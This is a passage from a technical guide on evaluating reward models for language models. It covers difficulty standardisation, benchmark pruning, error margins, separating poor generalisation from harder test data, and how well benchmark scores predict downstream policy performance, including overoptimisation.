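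### Standardising results from different pools

Epidemiologists compare death rates between a young population and an old one by reweighting both to the same mix of ages, which they call direct standardisation. The same method works for two hypothetical reward models whose developers used different pools:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs in its pool | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy on easy pairs | 90% | 92% |
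| Accuracy on hard pairs | 60% | 66% |
| Published accuracy | 81% | 74% |
| Accuracy at an even mix | 75% | 79% |

Model A's published score is $0.7\times90+0.3\times60=81\%$, and its standardised score is $0.5\times90+0.5\times60=75\%$. Standardising in the same way raises model B's score from 74% to 79%. B is better on both kinds of pair, so it would lead whenever both models were scored on the same mix, by 2 points if all the pairs were easy and by 6 if all were hard.

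A significance test on the published scores would not have revealed the problem. If each pool has 400 independent pairs, A's published lead of 7 points is more than twice its standard error. B's standardised lead of 4 points has a margin of error of about ±6, so these pools are too small to show that B is better, but they do show that A's published lead came from its easier pool.

Reweighting assumes that "easy" means the same thing in both pools. If pool A's developers graded the difficulty of pairs by quality gap and pool B's developers used a panel of models, the strata don't correspond and reweighting can't fix this. Reweighting by shares of pairs also works for Kendall's tau when there are no ties, but not for Spearman's rho.

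### Matching a pool to a target by pruning

With continuous difficulty estimates, an evaluator can match a target mix without dividing pairs into strata. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties. They measure how far it is from the target distribution by the average distance that items would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the Rasch model. The average distance from an even spread was at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks, and it was 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

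This distance limits how misleading the benchmark can be. If the difference between two models changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty, the measured difference is off by at most $L$ times the distance. For example, if one model's lead never changes faster than 10 points per full length of the difficulty scale, the lead measured on MATH-500 is off by at most 1.6 points, so only a lead smaller than that could reverse.

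To bring a benchmark closer to the target, Sun and colleagues remove items by quantile matching:

1. Rescale the difficulties so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1.
2. Choose how many items to keep, $k$, and the target distribution.
3. Divide the target into $k$ parts of equal probability and find the midpoint of each, which is the quantile at $(t-\tfrac12)/k$ for $t=1,\dots,k$.
4. Go through these midpoints in order, and for each one keep the closest item not yet chosen.

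For example, suppose ten pairs have difficulties of 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.45, 0.75 and 1. To select five evenly spread pairs, the algorithm uses midpoints of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It keeps the pairs at 0.08, 0.33, 0.45, 0.75 and 1, which raises the average difficulty from 0.32 to 0.52.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on eight mathematics benchmarks with an even spread as the target. They ranked language models on each pruned benchmark and compared that ranking with the ranking by average score on the other seven.

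| Version of the benchmark | Average Spearman's rho | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.890 | 0.802 |
| Pruned at random | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| Pruned by quantile matching | 0.930 | 0.848 |

Random pruning made almost no difference, so the gain comes from which items the algorithm keeps. But the gain is small. A rise of 0.046 in tau means that about one and a half more of the 66 pairs among the twelve models are in the right order. More than half of the average gain comes from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where rho rose from 0.601 to 0.790. On three of the eight benchmarks, rho did not change. The difficulty estimates also came from the same models that the benchmarks then ranked, which an evaluator of reward models should avoid.

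None of the 25 benchmarks tests reward models, so we don't know whether the method works for them. Sampling evenly across difficulty levels takes a larger share of items from the hard end, where there are few items and wrong labels tend to be more common. Choosing pairs one at a time also breaks up the sets of responses needed to measure recovery. An evaluator could address both problems by rechecking the labels of the hardest pairs and selecting whole prompts by their average difficulty.

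Using an even spread as the default is also open to question. Sun and colleagues prove that it is the safest choice when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ, because the difference measured on an evenly spread pool always equals the average difference across the scale. But their proof takes the scale as given. Measuring difficulty by failure rate instead of a Rasch estimate, for instance, would keep the pairs in roughly the same order but change which pool counts as evenly spread. A target based on the intended use is better whenever one is available.

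Pruning can't help if the pool has no pairs at some level of difficulty. AIME24, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, has none in a range covering 18% of the difficulty scale, so a model that improved only in that range might show no gain. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing problems to fill such gaps. In each of three tests, adding one rewritten problem made a real improvement detectable, though they had trained the models to improve at about that problem's difficulty. To fill gaps in a pool for reward models, an evaluator would have to generate and label new responses.

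### Margins of error

For $n$ independent pairs and a measured accuracy of $A$, the standard error is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. An accuracy of 70% on 400 pairs has a margin of ±4.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs.

Overlap between pairs from the same prompt widens this margin. If the 400 pairs come from 67 prompts with four responses each, the margin for a scorer that guesses is ±5.9 points instead of ±4.9. Differences in difficulty between prompts can widen it much further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for language models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages multiplied the standard error by 3 on one test but by only 1.1 on another.

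Many evaluators still ignore this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the ±4.5 points were too small by that much, the real margin would be between ±7.5 and ±11.

Bootstrapping handles the overlap without a special formula. Landesberg uses it with the prompt as the unit:

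1. Draw prompts at random from the pool, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Each prompt brings all of its responses and pairs.
2. Compute the score in each stratum and combine the strata with the fixed weights.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

One prompt can supply both easy and hard pairs, as the blue-sky prompt does, so the evaluator should bootstrap by resampling prompts from the whole pool instead of resampling each stratum separately. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula for clustered data is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for rank correlations and recovery, which lack a formula that simple.

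A judge that samples its verdicts adds another source of error. Averaging several verdicts on each pair reduces this error, but the repeats don't count as extra pairs. In an example by Miller where difficulty is evenly spread, two samples per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples cuts it by more than two thirds. Repeats don't help with a reward model that always gives a response the same score.

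### Comparing two reward models

Two reward models should be tested on the same pairs. Suppose one scores 70% and the other 74% on 400 independent pairs. Treating the two scores as separate experiments gives the 4-point lead a margin of ±6.2 points. But the models are both right on many pairs and both wrong on many others, and those pairs don't affect the lead. If the higher-scoring model alone is right on 49 pairs and the other alone is right on 33, the margin is ±4.4 points.

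That interval is still too wide to establish the lead. The evaluator would need about 1,000 shared pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or nearly 2,000 pairs per model if each model were scored on a separate set. Both numbers would be higher with several pairs per prompt. The evaluator can get a bootstrap interval for the lead by repeatedly resampling the prompts, scoring both models on each resample, and recording the difference.

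Stratifying the results also creates more chances to find a difference by luck. Six reward models form 15 pairs, and testing each pair in three strata makes 45 comparisons. Even if all six models were equally good, about two of these comparisons would appear significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all comparisons, including those the user might not have planned to report. It also calculates how many items a planned comparison needs.

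### A reporting template

For best-of-n selection, Landesberg recommends reporting at least the pooled correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery, and how often the judge picks the best response. The template adds the details a reader needs to interpret or reweight the score. Its example figures are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Best of four responses from policy P to customer questions |
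| Pool | 400 prompts with four responses each, all from P; 2,100 pairs with different gold ratings |
| Gold labels | Average of three human ratings from 1 to 5; estimated label errors of 3% on easy pairs and 12% on hard pairs |
| Strata | Easy: gap of at least 1.5 points. Hard: any smaller gap. Rule fixed before scoring |
| Measure | Within-prompt pairwise accuracy, with tied scores half right |
| Result by stratum | Easy: 93% ± 2 on 900 pairs. Hard: 64% ± 4 on 1,200 pairs |
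| Weights and combined score | 43% easy and 57% hard, as in P's responses: 76% ± 3. Equal weights: 79% |
| Selection | Pooled correlation 0.75, within-prompt correlation 0.70, recovery 68%, best response chosen for 54% of prompts |
| Comparison | 4 points ahead of reward model Q on the same pairs (95% interval 1 to 7) |
| Uncertainty | 2,000 bootstrap resamples of whole prompts |
| Released data | Every score, gold rating and stratum |

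## Telling poor generalisation from a harder test

Reward models often score lower on new data than on data like their training set. This may be because they generalise poorly or because the new pairs are harder. Researchers in image recognition met the same problem earlier. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new set of test images for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the originals. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers were almost exactly as accurate as they had been on the original images.

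### Crossing familiarity with difficulty

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs easy and hard pairs from both familiar and new data, graded by the same rule. The familiar pairs should come from the same source as the training data but not from the training set itself, or the score will partly measure memory. A constructed example gives four accuracies:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
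|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 95% | 70% |
| New data | 93% | 68% |

The familiar easy cell is the baseline. A low score there points to a fault in the training, the labels or the test, and the evaluator should find it before interpreting anything else. The score in the familiar hard cell is 25 points lower here, and that drop is due to difficulty alone.

The new easy cell is the clearest test of generalisation, because difficulty can't explain a low score there and easy pairs tend to have the most reliable labels. A low score in the new hard cell means little by itself, since either poor generalisation or harder pairs could cause it. It has to be compared with the score predicted from the other three cells. If the score on easy pairs is two points lower on new data, and the drop is the same on hard pairs, the new hard score should be 68%. A much lower score would suggest that the model's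 finer distinctions don't carry over to the new data.

How much accuracy should fall on hard pairs, given the fall on easy ones, depends on the scale. If reward scores are quality plus normally distributed noise, 11% more noise lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% on easy pairs and from 70% to 68% on hard pairs, as in the table. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, the shift that lowers 95% to 93% would lower 70% to 62%. Only a large departure from the expected accuracy is therefore good evidence of a special problem with hard pairs.

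### Splitting a drop into two parts

Suppose 70% of the familiar pool is easy and 30% of the new pool is. The model's overall accuracy is then 87.5% on the familiar pool and 75.5% on the new one, a fall of 12 points. Let $w_k$ and $v_k$ be stratum $k$'s shares of the familiar and new pools, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ the model's accuracies there. The fall splits into two sums:

$$\sum_k w_kA_k-\sum_k v_kB_k=\underbrace{\sum_k(w_k-v_k)A_k}_{\text{mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k v_k(A_k-B_k)}_{\text{within strata}}$$

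The change in mix accounts for $0.4\times95-0.4\times70=10$ points, and weaker performance within strata accounts for $0.3\times2+0.7\times2=2$. This calculation applies standardisation to one model on two pools. If there are no ties, both effects are twice as large for Kendall's tau, which falls by 0.24, with 0.20 due to the mix.

The split is unique here only because accuracy falls by the same amount in both strata. If the model kept 95% on new easy pairs and fell to 60% on new hard ones, the total fall would be 17 points. The formula above attributes 10 points to the mix and 7 to the strata. An equally valid version, which measures the mix with the new accuracies and the strata with the familiar weights, attributes 14 to the mix and 3 to the strata.

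*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares performance on a shared distribution, which avoids having to choose one dataset's mix as the reference. The shared distribution gives most weight to cases common in both datasets, with each case's weight proportional to $wv/(w+v)$, where $w$ and $v$ are its shares of the two datasets. For these two pools, the shared mix is half easy and half hard. Moving from the familiar mix to the shared one lowers accuracy by 5 points, switching to the new pool's accuracies lowers it by another 5, and moving to the new mix lowers it by 7, so 5 of the 17 points come from within the strata.

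The method works for any way of grouping the data, including by difficulty, but only for groups that appear in both the familiar pool and the new one. If the new pool contains pairs harder than any in the familiar pool, there is no way to know how the model would have done on familiar pairs that hard.

Small losses within strata also take many pairs to detect. With 400 independent pairs in each of the four cells, the 95% margin is about ±4.6 points for the 2-point loss within strata and about ±2 points for the 10 points due to the mix. Narrowing the first margin to ±2 points would take about 2,100 pairs per cell.

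### Errors in the matching

Separating poor generalisation from a harder test depends on grading difficulty accurately. The new ImageNet test's creators tried to match the original's difficulty using the share of annotators who agreed that a label fitted an image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in this measure had biased the match. About ten annotators rated each image, and most of the candidates were probably less clear than the original test images. A candidate with a high rating was therefore more likely than an original image with the same rating to have received it by chance.

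They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile that always lands heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that never landed tails, the two piles look identical, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time when you flip them again.

With 40 new annotators per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop.

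The same bias can make a reward model appear to generalise poorly. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% on easy pairs and 70% on hard ones, in both familiar and new data, but the grading puts 10% of pairs in the wrong stratum. In the familiar pool, 5% of the pairs graded easy are actually hard, compared with 21% in the new pool, which has more hard pairs.

| | Graded easy | Graded hard | All pairs |
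|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 93.9% | 75.1% | 87.5% |
| New data | 89.9% | 71.1% | 77.5% |

The model seems to lose 4 points in each stratum. The formula would assign 6 points of the 10-point fall to the mix and 4 to weaker performance, although the model's performance hasn't weakened. More labels per pair reduce the error. The evaluator can also collect fresh labels for a random sample from every cell after matching, because the labels used for matching can't be used to detect this bias.

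### New wording, new prompts and new policies

The easiest way to hold difficulty constant is to keep the same pairs and change only how they are written. *reWordBench* (2025) does this with pairs from RewardBench and finds that the top reward models are brittle under small changes that should preserve the meaning or the ranking. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), reWordBench has 28 such transformations, and those that imitate everyday noise may not perfectly preserve meaning. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from pairs whose correct order has become less clear.

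*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a reward model for robots and tests it on new wordings of the instructions. Pairwise accuracy fell by 0.002 and the average Kendall's tau by 0.018. If the new wordings describe the same goals, the difficulty of the comparisons should barely have changed. This is a mild test of generalisation because training had already included several wordings of each instruction.

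*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that crosses new prompts with new wording. It compares ordinary (explicit) reward models with implicit ones, which have no separate output for the score and instead score a response by how much training has raised the language model's probability of writing it. The researchers trained both kinds to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree.

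| Prompts | Responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Original | 100% | 100% |
| New | Original | 100% | 100% |
| Training | Paraphrased | 100% | 2.2% |
| New | Paraphrased | 100% | 1.9% |

Changing the prompts made no difference, but paraphrasing almost completely reversed the implicit models' choices. Difficulty can't explain the reversal, because the explicit models got every paraphrased pair right. Razin and colleagues attribute it to how implicit models learn from particular words, where raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning.

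They then trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, starting from six language models. These are average accuracies:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code pairs from other datasets | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The middle row roughly controls for difficulty, apart from any quality differences that the rewriting blurred, but the bottom row doesn't. The implicit models score 7 points higher on the bottom row than on familiar data, probably because those pairs are easier for them. So we can't treat the explicit models' 13-point fall as a measure of generalisation alone.

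A new policy changes both the style of the responses and the quality gaps between them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that implicit reward models lost up to 7% accuracy on another policy's responses. That drop could come from unfamiliar style, closer pairs, or both. An evaluator can separate these causes by having the old and new policies answer the same prompts and comparing accuracy at equal quality gaps. The survey also cites a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% with translated prompts, and to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the responses. Translating the prompts leaves the responses unchanged, but random words can damage the better response as much as the worse one.

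New benchmarks often change several things at once. Malik and colleagues used harder comparisons, asked models to pick the one correct response out of four, and brought in new prompts, about 70% of them from unpublished conversations with chatbots. The four-response format alone could account for much of the 20-point drop. If the scores of all responses have equal, normally distributed noise, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly picks the correct response out of four about 78% of the time.

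### New preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt when the best style of response depends on the prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 instances starts from one request and four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best choice. In one instance, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty one suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so there are twelve prompts per instance.

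Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and judges. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The best accuracy at picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, from a judge based on Qwen3-235B that ranks all four responses together.

The controls rule out several simple explanations for these scores:

- Symbolic checks of mathematical answers and tests of code keep out reasoning responses with wrong answers.
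- Language models rated the responses, and Zhou and Li dropped sets with an average quality below 7 out of 10. They also removed safety instances in which a response refused to answer.
- Each response is the right choice for one group of prompts and the wrong choice for the other three. A scorer that ignores the prompt and always prefers, say, the longest response therefore gets exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of selections.

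RM-Mistral-7B scored 96.9% on the Chat section of RewardBench but gets 50.0% and 25.2% on RMGAP, no better than that scorer. Some judges do even worse on pairs, but for a different reason. They score each response separately from 1 to 10, which produces ties, and RMGAP counts every tie as an error.

Response length is still uncontrolled. Responses average 528 tokens at the least verbose of the five levels and 1,117 at the most verbose, so a scorer could improve its results by matching length to cues in the prompt while missing the rest of the preference.

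RMGAP has no matched pool of familiar preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1% on Malik and colleagues' benchmark and 46.6% on RMGAP. Both benchmarks mostly involve picking one response from four, but they don't share difficulty strata, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from poor generalisation and how much from harder comparisons. Difficulty probably also explains some of the differences within RMGAP. The best reward model scores 73.1% on chat and 65.9% on reasoning, and Zhou and Li suggest that mathematics and code leave less room for differences in style. The distance between two responses' style settings ranges from 8 to 20 levels and could serve as a rough measure of difficulty when comparing subjects.

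Zhou and Li conclude that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good selection, but the figures for their best reward model show no special weakness at selection. Under equal, normally distributed noise, 70% accuracy on pairs implies picking the right response out of four about 47% of the time, and this model did so 49.2% of the time.

Comparing paraphrases is better controlled because the responses stay the same. The best reward model gave the same ranking for all three phrasings in 58% of cases, and the Qwen3-235B judge did so in only 16%, although their accuracy was almost equal. This measure is strict because it also penalises swaps between two responses that are both wrong for the prompt.

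*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tests preferences from ten cultures but doesn't match the difficulty of the comparisons between them. Its best judge scores 71.5% on English and 79.8% on Thai. The judge is unlikely to be less familiar with English than with Thai, so the English comparisons are probably harder. An evaluator can't use these scores alone to decide which cultures a reward model understands worst.

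### Harder problems than in training

Developers often need a reward model to judge problems harder than any that people have labelled for it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems, and used them on levels 4 and 5. They sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by voting. Weighting the votes by the reward model's scores beat a plain majority vote, and by more on the harder problems.

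The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Training a policy on the correct answers to easy problems raised its accuracy on hard ones from 12.2% to 14.1%. Adding the reward model, which also let the policy practise on hard problems, raised it to 14.9%, a further gain of about two problems out of roughly 260.

In coding, a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the solution it scored highest out of 16. With the larger policy, this raised average accuracy from 14.5% to 25.8% on interview-level problems and from 4.4% to 10.0% on competition problems.

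These experiments report results by difficulty level but don't keep the pairs equally difficult. They score the chosen answers, and those scores also depend on how often the policy produces a correct answer. The coding results don't include a reward model trained on hard problems, so they show that the one trained on easy problems is useful, but not how far it falls short of one trained on hard problems.

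*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) makes that comparison for language models by measuring how much of the gain from hard training data a model also gets from easy data. If a model scores 40% on hard questions without training, 60% after training on hard data and 56% after training on easy data, the easy data has recovered 80% of the gain. The paper found that easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gain, with signs of a decline when the training and test data were very far apart in difficulty.

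*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reached a less optimistic conclusion. It trained models on one of ten difficulty levels at a time, tested them on all ten, and found limited generalisation from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Generalisation weakened as the gap between the training and test levels grew, which is consistent with the decline in the earlier study. Neither study tested reward models.

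Another line of work tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked such models and judges to find the first wrong step in solutions to increasingly hard mathematics problems. They report F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one:

| Scorer | GSM8K (school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
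|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini (judge) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Difficulty isn't controlled between these columns. Harder problems have longer solutions, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the weaker solution writers from the two hardest sets. Labels for the harder problems are also less certain. The first three annotators all agreed on 67% of the solutions containing an error for the school problems, but only 48% for Omni-MATH.

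Comparing scorers on the same test sets removes some of these problems. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B's score falls by 50 points and the Qwen model's by 24, although they start almost level. Both models are tested on the same questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why Skywork's score falls twice as far. Zheng and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's smaller fall to its training data, all of which was labelled by people. However, they set Skywork's cut-off for a correct step at the value that worked best on GSM8K, which may have made its fall look larger.

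Later process reward models still score lower on harder problems. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 82.4 on GSM8K and 66.3 on Omni-MATH. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports strong generalisation from easier to harder problems, on the evidence that its small model, trained only on MATH, beats a Skywork model of similar size on the two hardest sets. This shows that the model ranks higher on hard problems, but the test sets differ in the same uncontrolled ways. *PRMBench* (2025) tries to keep difficulty consistent across its test samples so that it can compare how well models detect different kinds of error.

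### Repeating the split under several definitions

A serious objection to all this is that no pair has a single difficulty. A pair of proofs may be easy for a reward model trained on mathematics and hard for one trained on chat, and a one-point quality gap in poetry may not be comparable with a one-point gap in code. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* found that several sensible measures of hardness disagree about which data is hardest. Exact matching is therefore out of reach, and an evaluator should repeat the split under several definitions. For the 12-point fall, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

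| Definition of difficulty | From the mix | Within strata |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 7 points | 5 points |
| Annotator agreement | 9 points | 3 points |
| Failure rate of a panel of models | 11 points | 1 point |

The evaluator could then report that weaker performance within strata accounts for 1 to 5 points of the fall and that, under every definition, most of the fall comes from the mix of easy and hard comparisons.

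The definitions of difficulty also tend to err in different directions. Quality gaps can miss other things that make a new subject hard, and the formula then counts that extra difficulty as poor generalisation. Using a panel of models can cause the opposite error. If the panel's models were trained on data similar to that of the model under test, they will also fail on unfamiliar pairs. Those pairs will then be graded as hard, and the formula will attribute a real failure to generalise to the mix of easy and hard pairs.

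When the definitions disagree too much to be useful, the evaluator can train a second reward model on labelled pairs from the new source, using the same base model and about as many pairs as the original, and test both on held-out pairs from that source. Suppose the original scores 75.5%. If the second model scores 90%, a model of this kind can judge these pairs well, and the original generalises poorly to them. If it scores 77%, training on the new source makes little difference, and the pairs are probably hard or badly labelled.

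## Checking that the score predicts downstream performance

A reward model that scores well on a fixed pool does not guarantee a good policy. Researchers test how well a pool predicts downstream performance by using several reward models to select responses or train policies, then comparing the results with the models' scores on the pool. Including both very weak and very strong reward models makes the prediction look better, much as including easy pairs raises accuracy.

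### Overoptimisation

A good score can mislead mainly because of overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises the reward, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem.

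Researchers measure how hard a policy has been pushed by its KL divergence, which shows how far its responses have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n selection this is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues' curve for the gain in true quality is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how soon the reward model's errors catch up. The table applies this to two constructed reward models, P ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$) and Q ($\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$):

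| Gain in true quality | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Q | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.06 |

P is better for light selection, but its gain peaks at about 43 candidates and then shrinks. Q is far better under heavy selection. No single score on a fixed pool can rank P and Q correctly for both uses, so a validation result applies only to optimisation of similar strength.

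### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In a controlled test, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a policy against each reward model by best-of-n selection and by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

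Their outcome is policy regret, the quality lost by optimising against the reward model instead of the gold standard. They estimate it from the share of the possible gain that the policy keeps:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the gold standard. If $\pi_0$, $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ score 2, 5 and 6, then $\pi$ achieves 75% of the gain that $\pi^*$ does. The higher this percentage, the lower the regret.

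The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and compared it with this share:

| Agreement between accuracy and the share of gain kept | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Accuracy is informative, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies with very different regret. The bottom row uses mean reciprocal rank to show how well accuracy identifies the reward model that leads to the best policy. Always picking the second-best model would score 0.50. Under PPO, the most accurate reward model was often not the best choice.

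Overoptimisation explains part of the scatter. As selection became stronger, the policies' gold scores hardly fell with one gold standard, but with another they fell for nearly all the reward models, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

Reward models in real use may be harder to rank than these ten. Flipping labels produces an orderly series from clean to noisy, while reward models from different developers also differ in base model, data and biases. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent ones would.

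### Which comparisons predict best

In the same experiment, harder comparisons predicted downstream performance better than easy ones, even for ordinary chat prompts, though the margins of error are wide. On chat prompts, the share of gain kept under best-of-n had a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section and 0.68 with accuracy on Chat Hard. Under PPO, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50.

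How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the subject of the pairs. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on Chat pairs. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy on mathematics pairs and the outcome on mathematics prompts was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO training.

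They also sorted many responses to each prompt by gold score and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs compared middle-ranked with low-ranked responses for best-of-n, and high-ranked with middle-ranked responses for PPO. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to compare better responses. An evaluator who expects heavy optimisation should include more comparisons near the top of the quality range.

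Using the policy's own responses mattered less. Pools built from a single language model's responses correlated with the best-of-n outcome at 0.64 to 0.70, and the policy's own responses correlated least. RewardBench's original pairs, which come from many models, reached 0.75. For PPO, the policy's own responses did best, at 0.65 compared with 0.61 for the original pairs, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

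The score can predict downstream performance less well when the prompts change. As Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase more of the pool's prompts, the score's correlation with PPO results fell steadily, while its correlation with best-of-n results changed little.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two gave better predictions, but not by much:

| Measure on the pool | Rho with best-of-n outcome | Rho with PPO outcome |
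|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Spearman's rho, five responses | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Chatterjee's xi, five responses | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |

The gain from extra responses is about the size of the error bars, and the differences between coefficients are even smaller. Five responses also cost more to label than two. When the researchers held the number of pairwise labels constant and allowed for labelling noise, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

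### Sixteen ways to build a mathematics pool

Small changes to a pool can matter far more than the choice of coefficient. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, built 16 pools from the same 500 mathematics problems and tested 14 public reward models on them. They compared the scores with a measure of overoptimisation:

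$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The curve $f$ shows how quality rises with stronger selection when the gold standard chooses the response, and $g$ shows the same when the reward model chooses. If $\gamma$ is 0, the reward model does as well as the gold standard at every selection strength up to $k$. Measuring $\gamma$ requires scoring 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems, or more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so predicting it from a small pool would save much work.

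The table shows how well some of the pools did, with correct answers as the gold standard and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the policy. The last column is $r^2$, the square of Pearson's correlation.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Scoring rule | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | Pair | 0.03 |
| One, written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | Pair | 0.25 |
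| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | Pair | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Pair | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o response | Three styles of one GPT-4o response | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Every correct one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 |

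The top row is RewardBench's design for mathematics, and its scores barely predict $\gamma$. The human-written correct solutions average 219 tokens because they skip steps, while the wrong ones tend to be long. A reward model's score on these pairs therefore depends heavily on how it treats length. Rewriting the correct solutions raises their average to 407 tokens. Neither this change nor varying the source of the wrong answers helped much alone, but together they raised $r^2$ to 0.82.

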